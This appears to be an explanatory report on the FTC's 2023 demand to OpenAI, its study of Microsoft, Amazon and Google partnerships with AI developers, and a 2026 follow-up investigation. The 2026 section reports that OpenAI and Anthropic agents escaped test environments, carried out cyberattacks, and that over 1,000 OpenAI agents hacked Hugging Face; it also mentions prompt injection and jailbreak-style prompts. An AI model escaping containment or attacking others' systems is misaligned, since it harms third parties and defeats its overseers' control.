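# The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and its study of AI partnerships

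## The FTC's powers over AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces both consumer-protection law and competition law. As of 2023, Congress had passed no general law on artificial intelligence, so the agency turned to the powers it uses on other industries. Between July 2023 and January 2025, it used them to investigate OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over possible harm to consumers. It also studied the deals that tied OpenAI and its rival Anthropic to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for their possible effects on competition. The two inquiries rest on different parts of the law, and the findings of one do not decide the other.

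The main dates are these:

- July 2023: The FTC sends OpenAI a civil investigative demand (CID), a compulsory request for documents and answers, in a consumer-protection investigation.
- January 2024: The FTC orders Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to answer questions for a study of their partnerships.
- July 2024: The FTC, the US Justice Department and the British and EU competition authorities sign a joint statement on competition in AI.
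- 17 January 2025: The FTC's Office of Technology publishes its staff report on the partnerships, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).
- 30 September 2026: The FTC confirms a new investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

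### What Section 5 forbids

The FTC would base nearly any action against an AI company on Section 5 of the FTC Act. It outlaws both "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (consumer-protection law) and "unfair methods of competition" (competition law).

Deception is the simpler idea. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means, roughly, that it bears on what the consumer decides to do. Suppose a chatbot company tells users that it never trains models on their conversations, and then does. A reasonable user would believe the promise, and many users would have kept their medical history out of the chat had they known the truth. The company's conduct would be deceptive even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. A company can also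 run into trouble when it changes terms that were accurate when users agreed to them. FTC staff warned AI companies in February 2024 that quietly changing their terms of service could be unfair or deceptive, and the FTC staff report cites that warning in its discussion of training data.

A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. Under the law, as the FTC overview describes it, a practice is unfair if it does people substantial harm or probably will, they could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and no benefit to them or to competition outweighs it. For example, a chatbot company might promise nothing about security and leave years of conversations about debts and illnesses exposed through a flaw that would take a day to fix. The exposure harms users, they could not reasonably have avoided it because they have no way to inspect the company's servers, and saving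 a day's work does not outweigh the harm.

Cases about wrong answers are harder. If a chatbot confidently gives someone bad medical advice, the injury may well be substantial. But the company can reply that users could have avoided the harm, because an on-screen notice told them to check the answers, and that many other people got useful answers. The result would then depend on whether people actually check and how much weight the useful answers deserve, neither of which is obvious in advance.

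The competition half of Section 5 covers anything that would violate the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against cartels and monopolisation, or the Clayton Act, which among other things prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. For example, a company that rents out computing power might own a stake in one chatbot maker and refuse to serve the others. The objection would be that the other chatbot makers could no longer compete, even if nobody had lied to users and every chatbot was safe.

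The FTC can in principle also challenge unfair methods of competition that neither the Sherman Act nor the Clayton Act covers, but it has rarely done so. Commissioner Mark Meador argued in September 2026 for using this standalone power more ambitiously, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*.

### What the FTC can win

A company does not ordinarily pay a fine for its first violation of Section 5.

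When the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, they can bring a case inside the agency or go to a federal court. Inside the agency, an administrative law judge holds a trial and issues a first decision. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, and the company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. If the FTC wins, it orders the company to stop. A company can also settle by signing a consent order without admitting liability. The FTC takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before it decides whether to make the consent order final. In federal court, the FTC can ask for an injunction, which is also an order to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency cannot use this power to make a company pay back what it took.

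The FTC can also seek refunds through a slower process. After it wins a case inside the agency and the appeals are over, it can sue for consumer redress, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That standard is awkward to apply to AI, because a company could argue that its conduct was new and that even its own engineers could not fully predict how the technology would behave.

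Fines mostly come later. A company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, so a first order matters largely for what it makes possible the second time. There are other routes to a fine:

- A company may knowingly break one of the FTC's trade regulation rules, which define particular practices as unfair or deceptive.
- It may break one of the more specific consumer statutes for which Congress has provided penalties.
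- It may do something that it actually knows the FTC has already held unlawful in a litigated case against somebody else.

### Demands and study orders

Before any of this the FTC has to find out what happened, and its two inquiries into AI used different tools. The OpenAI investigation ran on a CID. The partnership study ran on orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study a market without suspecting anyone of anything. The main differences, drawn from the FTC overview, are these:

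| | CID | 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An investigation of possible lawbreaking | A wish to understand companies or a market; no specific enforcement purpose needed |
| What the recipient must provide | Documents, physical items, oral testimony, written reports and answers | Written reports or answers about its business, conduct and relations with other companies |
| How the recipient can object | A petition asking the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand | The same |
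| What follows a refusal | The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand | The FTC can go to court, and a daily penalty starts thirty days after a notice of default |
| What the public normally sees | Nothing, unless the FTC brings a case, settles or discloses the investigation | Often a report |

Journalists tend to call a CID a subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, did so when reporting that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms. The two are similar, but the FTC's consumer-protection bureau may use only CIDs to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A CID is also stronger in one respect, because it can require a company to answer questions in writing as well as hand over existing documents.

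FTC investigations are generally non-public. The agency may acknowledge one if the company has already disclosed it, or if the commissioners decide that doing so is in the public interest. Even then, it may disclose very little. The Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the new AI investigation in September 2026 but declined to comment further. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing from a long silence after a CID, since the agency may still be working or may have lost interest.

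A 6(b) study is much more open. Section 6(f), in the U.S. Code (2011), allows the FTC to publish parts of what it collects when doing so serves the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. The FTC may share such material with other law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential.

Because of this limit, the staff report aggregates or anonymises the companies' information where necessary. For example, it quotes one cloud partner's view that computing power is now the main constraint on the quality of AI models, but the footnote gives only "Respondent Document Submission", so readers cannot tell whether the company is Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The report's cover also states that FTC staff make no assessment of whether anyone acted illegally, and that their views are not necessarily those of the Commission.

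### The layers of the AI industry

The partnerships make sense only in light of the industry's structure, which FTC staff describe as a stack of four layers. The bottom layer is chips that can do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's graphics processors. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, so a developer who has built on it cannot easily switch to another make. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design AI chips, but they rent out time on them rather than sell them. The second layer is the cloud. Cloud providers build and run data centres full of servers and rent out the computing power, which takes a great deal of capital. Microsoft spent $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. In the third layer, AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use this computing power and huge collections of text to train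 models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each. The top layer is the applications through which the public uses AI, such as ChatGPT or an AI feature in an office program. Companies can operate in several layers. Google designs chips, rents them out, trains its own Gemini models and builds them into its products, so it is Anthropic's supplier and competitor as well as its investor.

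### Why a partnership may escape merger review

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of certain large acquisitions and wait before completing them. Whether a deal qualifies depends on its value and on the size of the companies. Microsoft would almost certainly have had to give notice if it had tried to buy OpenAI outright. If either agency wants to examine a deal more closely, it issues a "second request" for information, and the companies cannot close the deal until they have complied and a further period has passed. A company that closes anyway risks an injunction and civil penalties.

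The waiting period gives the government time to object while the companies are still separate. In 2021 the FTC filed a complaint against Nvidia's proposed $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Federal Trade Commission*.

A cloud provider can invest billions of dollars in an AI developer without necessarily triggering this process. The duty to notify covers purchases of voting securities, assets, or interests in businesses that are not corporations. Non-voting shares are not voting securities, and neither is a loan that may convert into shares, at least until it converts. An interest in a partnership or limited liability company generally counts only if it gives the buyer control, which the rules define as a right to half the profits, or to half the assets if the business dissolves. A long-term contract to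 buy cloud services is an ordinary purchase of services. An investor that combines a non-voting stake with a cloud contract may therefore gain a share of the developer's success and a guaranteed customer without having to file.

Such a deal requires no notice or waiting period, but the Clayton Act's ban on anticompetitive acquisitions can still apply to it, and the FTC can sue after it closes. The practical reason for a 6(b) study is that staff must otherwise discover the terms themselves, after the money has moved and the engineers have started working together.

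The FTC had used the same tool before to examine a similar gap. In 2020, under its Republican chair Joe Simons, it began a study of acquisitions that Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them. The FTC found that the five companies had completed 616 such transactions, and it published the results in September 2021 by a vote of 5–0.

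About 65 percent of the deals were worth between $1 million and $25 million. But 94 exceeded the size threshold and went unreported because they either failed another criterion or qualified for an exemption. Counting deferred payments to the sellers would have put nine more above the threshold. More than three-quarters of the deals included non-compete clauses for founders and key employees. Lina Khan, by then the FTC's chair, said the findings showed a need to look for loopholes that let deals "fly under the radar".

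The figure of 616 counts purchases that fell outside merger review and does not show whether any of them hurt competition. The study behind it is still a good precedent for the AI study, because in both cases the FTC had reason to think that important deals were taking forms its ordinary process would not catch. Another such form appeared in 2024, when Microsoft, Amazon and Google each made a deal with an AI start-up (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively). According to press accounts that the FTC staff cite, the larger company in each deal hired the start-up's leading people and licensed its technology without buying the company.

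### Who runs the FTC

Five commissioners head the FTC when it is at full strength. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president also picks the chair, who sets much of the agency's direction.

Khan, whom President Biden had made chair in 2021, led the agency from the OpenAI demand through the staff report. The Senate confirmed two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, in March 2024 (FKKS, *FTC back to its full five commissioners*). They arrived after the partnership study had begun, and both later dissented from part of the staff report. In December 2024 President-elect Trump chose Ferguson as the next chair. *Trump announces Ferguson to serve as FTC chair* (McDowell and Villafranco, 2024) described the announcement and Khan's expected departure. The staff report came out three days before the change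 of administration.

Ferguson was still chair in September 2026, when Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* covered his defence of the agency's role in competition cases. Trump fired the two remaining Democrats in 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may do so. Techdirt sharply criticised the ruling for ending the independence of agencies like the FTC. Holyoak has also left, and the FTC website lists only Ferguson and Meador, both Republicans.

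Chris Mufarrige may soon become the FTC's third Republican commissioner. Godoy (2026), in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, reported on 1 December that the Senate was about to question him. Mufarrige runs the FTC's consumer-protection work, which includes investigations like the one into OpenAI.

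## The July 2023 demand to OpenAI and what followed

On 13 July 2023 the Washington Post published a redacted copy of a civil investigative demand (CID) to OpenAI from the FTC. The FTC had sent it that week, according to the opening of the Post's article, which OODA Loop reproduced. CNBC's *FTC investigating ChatGPT-maker OpenAI for possible consumer harm* (2023) reported that the FTC declined to comment but that a source familiar with the matter confirmed the document was authentic. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* called the leak extraordinary because such investigations are normally non-public.

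Two events in March 2023 help explain the demand. On 20 March OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details for about 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. On 30 March the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit research group in Washington, filed a complaint with the FTC. The group called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and asked the agency to investigate and halt further commercial releases.

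The FTC asked about the bug directly in the CID. How much the FTC relied on the complaint is less clear. Both the CID and the complaint drew on the GPT-4 System Card, in which OpenAI had described the model's known risks, but FTC staff could easily have found the card on their own.

### What the FTC asked for

The 20-page CID contained 49 questions and requests for 17 categories of documents, according to *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm Mintz. The questions concerned consumer protection. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had treated personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether it had put consumers at risk of harm, "including reputational harm".

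Many of the FTC's questions concerned training data. According to K-12 Dive, the agency asked for a detailed description of the data behind each large language model since mid-2020, including how OpenAI got the data and vetted the sources. It also asked whether the company had scraped websites or bought data from others, and what it did to remove personal information. OpenAI had written in the System Card that it removed such information "where feasible", which suggested to attorneys at ArentFox Schiff that some had stayed in. They saw a possible legal theory in this. Someone who posts about an illness on a social network is writing for other users, and a company that trains a chatbot on the post is using it for a purpose the writer never had in mind. If the FTC brought that case and won, OpenAI's competitors would be affected too, since they also train on web text.

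The FTC asked how many users the March bug had affected, what it had exposed and what OpenAI did about it. It asked about other security incidents too, including "prompt injection" attacks, in which someone writes text that gets a model to ignore its instructions. It also asked how long OpenAI kept personal information and what happened when users asked it to delete their data. ArentFox Schiff expected the agency to check whether OpenAI honoured the choices it offered users, and thought the agency was less likely to try to create new rights for them.

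The FTC also asked about plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' services, and about the interface (API) that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A user who asks a travel plugin to book a hotel may give a home address to a company that OpenAI does not run. The agency therefore asked how OpenAI tested and audited these connections and what limits it put on the other companies' use of the data.

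On risk assessment, the FTC asked how OpenAI checked a product's safety before launch, how it retrained its models, and what complaints it had received about the "safety challenges" in the System Card. The challenges ranged from false answers and hateful content to cyberattacks, weapons and job losses. ArentFox Schiff thought the agency wanted both to learn about an unfamiliar technology and to find evidence that contradicted OpenAI's public statements. Learning seems the more likely purpose for a subject like job losses, because it is hard to see how Section 5 would make a company liable for them.

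The remaining questions dealt with false statements about real people and with marketing. As legal cases, the two would present quite different difficulties.

### False statements about real people

The FTC asked OpenAI how it handled reports that its models had made "false, misleading, disparaging, or harmful statements" about individuals, how it tested for such statements, and whether it treated public figures differently.

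Suppose an employer asks ChatGPT about a job applicant, ChatGPT invents a fraud conviction, and the applicant does not get the job. To show that OpenAI acted unfairly, the FTC would first have to prove actual or likely substantial injury. A lost job should count, but under the agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional distress and other subjective harms ordinarily do not. The FTC would therefore have a weak case unless it found people who had lost money or work, or good evidence that such losses were likely.

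The FTC would have less trouble showing that the victim could not reasonably have avoided the harm. OpenAI can tell its users to check the answers, but the applicant may never have used ChatGPT and may never learn what it told the employer.

Whether the harm outweighed the benefit would probably depend on how the FTC defined the practice. If the FTC defined it as releasing a chatbot that sometimes gets facts wrong, the benefits would include everything useful that ChatGPT does, and the agency would likely lose. There would be almost no benefit to weigh if the practice were defined as ignoring repeated complaints about the same false statement when a simple filter would stop it. That would explain why the agency asked so much about how OpenAI dealt with complaints.

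A private lawsuit shows how hard it can be to prove injury. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023 after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters could not show any damage. Defamation law has its own tests, but the FTC would have much the same difficulty proving injury if it relied on statements that nobody acted on.

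### Marketing claims

The FTC asked OpenAI for all its advertisements and public statements about the capabilities and accuracy of its products, and for its disclosures of the products' limits, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. It also asked for any research on how well consumers understood the products.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it announced that the model was 40 percent more likely than its predecessor to give factual responses on the company's internal evaluations. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that this claim, or the impression it left, was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It could do so by proving that the figure was wrong or that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for it, perhaps because the evaluations covered only a narrow set of questions. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to people's decisions,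 and accuracy very likely matters to someone choosing a chatbot.

OpenAI would have a decent defence. It said in the same announcement that GPT-4 was still not fully reliable, and a notice under the ChatGPT text box warned of inaccurate information. The FTC could answer that a small notice does not undo a strong impression. Research on consumer understanding would then matter. If OpenAI's own surveys found that most users ignored the notice and took fluent answers as fact, the defence would look much weaker.

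Deception seems the easier case to bring, because the FTC would not need to find an injured person or weigh the harm against the benefits of ChatGPT. But the case depends on what OpenAI's files contain, and OpenAI's answers to the FTC's demand are not public.

### Altman's response and Cruz's objections

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on the day of the leak. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) reported that Altman was disappointed the investigation had become public through a leak, which would "not help build trust", but that he promised to work with the FTC. He was "confident we follow the law" and wrote that OpenAI designed its systems to learn about the world, not about private individuals.

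The more detailed criticism came from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee that oversees the FTC. In a letter to Khan dated 11 September 2023, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published, Cruz argued that the agency was trying to regulate AI without any authority from Congress. (Cruz noted that ChatGPT had helped to draft the letter.)

Cruz first objected that the FTC had produced no evidence of a violation. He argued that Khan's public warnings were about what AI might do, and that the law requires more than "fearmongering and fanciful speculation". His objection reflects a serious worry that an agency able to send such demands on a hunch could steer an industry without ever writing a rule or winning a case. Answering 49 multi-part questions is expensive, and a company may change its product just to avoid the next set.

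The legal bar for a CID is low, though. The FTC needs reason to believe that the recipient may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. Cruz stated this threshold roughly correctly, but then asked Khan for proof that the FTC had reason to believe OpenAI "violated Section 5". The FTC needs to meet that standard only when it files a complaint. The March bug had also exposed people's payment details. The objection is stronger against the open-ended questions about training data.

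Cruz next argued that the FTC polices what people do with products and should leave their design alone. He compared inspecting an AI model to prevent discrimination to regulating the design of a mobile phone to enforce the do-not-call list. The analogy works well for a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer. It fits ChatGPT less well, because OpenAI runs the service and its system writes each answer, whereas a phone maker does not place the calls. The FTC had also challenged a product's design before, alleging in its 2022 case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, that turning on voice and text chat by default for children was unfair.

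The objection about speech is the hardest to dismiss. According to Cruz, FTC staff told the committee at a briefing in June 2023 that they were looking for ways to determine whether training data was biased or contained "misinformation". An official who sorts text this way is judging political speech, which the Constitution protects. In the CID, the FTC asked about "disinformation" and "harms of representation", neither of which Congress has outlawed. It also asked about users who had written prompts to get around ChatGPT's rules, a request Cruz called "a new form of surveillance".

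The FTC can defend most of its demand. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and a question about a leaked card number does not concern anyone's opinions. Even the question about disinformation may be legitimate if its purpose is to check OpenAI's claims about its own safeguards. But Cruz was right to object if the agency meant to decide which training texts were acceptable.

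### The case that existing law is enough

Khan held that Congress had already given the FTC the authority it needed. In April 2023, officials from the FTC and three other federal agencies said in a joint statement that their existing powers "apply to the use of automated systems". Mintz lists Section 5 and two statutes on credit among the laws the FTC relied on.

The main argument for this view is that Section 5 bans unfair and deceptive practices without naming technologies. The FTC used it against Eli Lilly in 2002 after the drug company disclosed the email addresses of more than six hundred people on Prozac, and against Facebook in 2011 over its privacy promises. Congress had passed no special law on email lists or social networks. In 2015, a federal appeals court rejected the hotel group Wyndham's argument that the unfairness test did not cover poor cybersecurity.

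These precedents strongly support the questions about security, privacy and advertising, but they offer much less support for a theory that a model is unlawful because of the opinions in its training data. Both sides could therefore be right about different parts of the CID.

### No public outcome

The investigation does not appear to have led to a public complaint, settlement or closing letter. The FTC may have closed it without an announcement, left it open, or merged it into its 2026 investigation.

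Public-records requests are unlikely to settle this, because the FTC Act exempts material that companies hand over under compulsory process from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. MuckRock's *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* records a request for the investigative file and any final reports, although it describes the investigation as one into "anticompetitive practices", which the CID did not concern.

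The change of administration added to doubts about the investigation. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to ensure that none advanced legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". That review covered the OpenAI investigation, but the FTC does not appear to have announced how the review affected it.

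The review did affect another AI case. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake product reviews, and cited the Action Plan. The case had rested partly on the theory that Rytr gave others the means to deceive. ArentFox Schiff had suggested in 2023 that the FTC might use the same theory against OpenAI, for example if its models made data breaches easy to commit. Such a case looks much less likely after the Rytr decision. A case about OpenAI's own promises or security would not depend on that theory.

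### Companion chatbots

The FTC continued to examine chatbots after the Action Plan. In September 2025, under Republican leadership, it opened a 6(b) study of AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or fictional character. It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. The orders came about two weeks after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over their son's conversations with ChatGPT.

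The companies had 45 days to answer under oath. The questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* are far more specific than most of those in the 2023 CID. The agency asked for monthly revenue and user numbers by age group, the time people spent chatting each day, and the 100 most popular characters in each age group. It also asked how companies decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations with minors, which protective measures they had considered, and why they had rejected any of them. Companies also had to describe any features likely to make people chat longer or more often.

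The FTC could use these answers to see whether a company earned more from the habits that put children at risk. If it did, and had rejected a cheap safeguard, the FTC would have a good start on an unfairness case. But the FTC accused nobody in the order. It also required recipients to tell staff if they had already provided the same information in response to an earlier CID, an instruction that could apply to OpenAI.

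### The 2026 investigation

The New York Post broke the news of the FTC's new investigation of AI companies on 30 September 2026, and the agency confirmed it the same day. AI executives had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

Accounts of when the investigation began are not quite consistent. An FTC official told the New York Post that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago", but also that he had done so before the Hugging Face incident, according to Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*. OpenAI disclosed in July that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An investigation that began before then was months old by the end of September. CBS News reported that,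 according to the FTC spokesperson, the investigation began "this summer", which is compatible with June or July.

The FTC is looking at whether OpenAI and Anthropic broke the FTC Act. Both had reported that their agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The basis for a consumer-protection case is not obvious, since the direct victims were other organisations and not chatbot subscribers. The FTC might argue that the companies misled customers about how safe their products were, or that weak controls put the public's data at risk.

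Reports differ on the role of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, counted it among the organisations under investigation, while Constantin wrote that the FTC planned to request information from it. Constantin's description seems safer, because Section 5 generally does not apply to genuine non-profits, but the FTC can send a CID to anyone who may have relevant information, and METR has tested the leading companies' models.

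The FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A source told Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC planned to question executives and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. A spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

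The requests and the legal argument both overlap a good deal with those of 2023. *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, a Chinese article by 杨, reports that an FTC official told the New York Post that existing law was sufficient and that the agency need not wait for new legislation. Khan held the same position when Cruz wrote to her. The official added that the FTC was not telling the companies to stop or change anything. Ferguson believes unsafe AI systems should not be released, but he told Fox News in September that big AI companies want complicated regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suing over particular conduct under existing law would be consistent with both views.

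On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its planned share sale to investors, the FTC sent demands for the company's executives to testify. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), the timing and the focus on Anthropic appeared to support the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence for that is thin, because the FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other, unnamed AI companies had also received demands to testify. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought a case.

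## What the partnership study asked and found

Six months after its demand to OpenAI, the FTC opened a separate inquiry into competition. On 24 January 2024 it sent 6(b) orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the FTC announcement, all three commissioners then in office voted for the study, and each company had 45 days to respond.

The orders covered the Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic partnerships. FTC staff picked them because press reports indicated they were the largest of their kind. Newspapers had already reported the main sums invested and the AI developers' promises to spend billions of dollars with their investors in return. But outsiders could not read the contracts, so they could not tell how much say a cloud provider had over its partner or what information passed between them.

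### The five requests

The FTC asked each company for:

1. The agreements, including any side letters, and every strategic reason the company had considered for the deal.
2. Evidence of its influence over its partner, including any say in product launches, prices and hiring, the subjects of regular meetings, and any board seats.
3. Analyses for senior management of how the deal might affect competition and the company's own market position.
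4. Senior management's documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access, limits on the partner's pricing, and the company's willingness to supply cloud or AI services to others.
5. Anything it had given to other governments that were asking about the same subjects.

Because the orders went to both sides of each deal, staff could compare a cloud provider's account with its partner's. The requests for internal documents were probably the most useful, since a memo executives wrote during negotiations is better evidence of their motives than an answer their lawyers drafted for a regulator.

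### The limits of the evidence

The companies supplied information through September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025. Amazon announced a second $4 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2024, so the staff report includes only what the companies had made public about that deal.

Staff did not question rival cloud providers, other AI developers or customers for the study. They wrote that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and they did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

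Confidentiality is the other big limit. The FTC (2024) promised the companies anonymity in its cover letter to the orders, but this is hard to preserve with only three cloud providers and two AI developers, because a small detail can identify a company. Staff therefore blacked out names, figures and sometimes whole sentences, and they worded many findings as applying to "at least one" partnership, which could mean one of the three or all of them. The toughest terms may therefore not all appear in any single contract.

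### The sums involved

The figures below are FTC staff's summary of company statements and press reports.

| | Microsoft-OpenAI | Amazon-Anthropic | Google-Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the AI developer | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| AI developer's cloud commitment | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the second $4 billion investment | At least $3 billion |

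The investments total $24.3 billion, but not all of that was cash already paid. Microsoft described $13 billion of its figure as "funding commitments", and Google had agreed to invest "up to" $2 billion on top of an earlier $550 million. Anthropic's reported commitment to Google was larger than Google's reported investment. Later deals are much larger. By April 2026, Anthropic had agreed to spend $100 billion on computing from Amazon, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026).

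### Equity, profits and revenue

Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic without getting voting rights. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described Amazon's terms in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), its decision on whether it could review the deal. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In its decision on Google's partnership with Anthropic, the CMA found that Google bought non-voting shares and also lent money through convertible notes.

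Microsoft's stake was harder to classify. In 2024 Microsoft was arguing that it did not own any of OpenAI and had only a right to a limited amount of profit, Semafor reported. Documents that Fortune (2023) saw shortly before Microsoft added $10 billion to its earlier $3 billion investment put the limit at $92 billion in all, about seven times the combined investment. Under the plan in those documents, certain other investors would first get their money back, and Microsoft would then receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its own investment. The exact split is uncertain, because a Fortune (2023) article from later that month put Microsoft's share at nearly half. The payments were a distant prospect, because OpenAI expected to lose more than $500 million in 2022.

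Unlike a share of profit, a share of revenue has to be paid even while the AI developer is losing money. Press reports had described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, including a cut of what the developers earned from their own APIs. FTC staff confirmed from internal documents that multiple partnerships shared revenue, but they blacked out the details. Microsoft and OpenAI each share revenue with the other, according to the CMA summary of its inquiry into that partnership. The two companies have since agreed to cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI-Microsoft cap AI revenue-sharing payouts at $38 billion* (2026). That cap is separate from the $92 billion limit on profit.

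At least some of the five companies also recognised that a cloud provider might one day buy its AI developer partner outright. Others were less keen on the idea.

### Consultation rights and board seats

An investor without voting rights can still have some influence. FTC staff found that under at least one partnership, the cloud provider's executives could consult with or advise the AI developer, and that at least one cloud provider got advance notice of important decisions. This wording was very cautious, given that the CMA had already disclosed that Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA decision on Google described similar rights.

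A right to be heard is much weaker than a veto. Anthropic could ignore Amazon's advice, although it may hesitate to do so because it depends on Amazon for computing power. FTC staff wrote that companies had used their rights to varying degrees, and that the rights differed in how much they could affect an AI developer's daily operations.

Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board, who could attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership, but OpenAI said it would keep meeting regularly with its stakeholders. Earlier, the investor Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023.

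### Exclusivity and parity

An exclusivity clause stops an AI developer from using other suppliers. In the clearest example, OpenAI publicly named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. Microsoft gave up the exclusivity in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google were non-exclusive, so it could rent computing power from both.

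A parity clause requires the AI developer to treat its partner's cloud platform as well as it treats its own service or another cloud. FTC staff found that at least one AI developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own API. Without such a clause, a developer with a new model that writes much better software could sell it only through its own API for the first month and win customers who would otherwise have gone through the cloud provider. The clause requires the developer to launch the model in both places at once.

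One cloud provider also wanted parity on features, prices, marketing and salespeople's commissions, though it called simultaneous access to new models its "core ask". Staff did not show that it got everything it wanted. Parity can benefit the cloud provider's customers, who get the newest models without opening another account, but the AI developer loses a way to attract customers to its own service.

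### Cloud commitments and circular spending

Under a cloud commitment, the AI developer promises to spend a set sum on its investor's cloud services, which it can use to train models, answer users' prompts or store data. The investor therefore gets its money back as cloud revenue, a pattern FTC staff call "circular spending".

At least one cloud provider had said publicly that its investment and the cloud commitment were separate deals handled by different teams. Staff found documents suggesting that multiple companies may have seen the two as linked. One cloud provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership.

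In a September 2023 contract with Amazon, for example, Anthropic reportedly promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, an average of $0.8 billion a year. Amazon's first investment in Anthropic was also $4 billion, but the cloud spending would not return all of it, because Amazon has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity that Anthropic uses.

This illustration assumes that each dollar of computing Anthropic buys costs Amazon 60 cents to supply. The staff report gives no figure for this cost.

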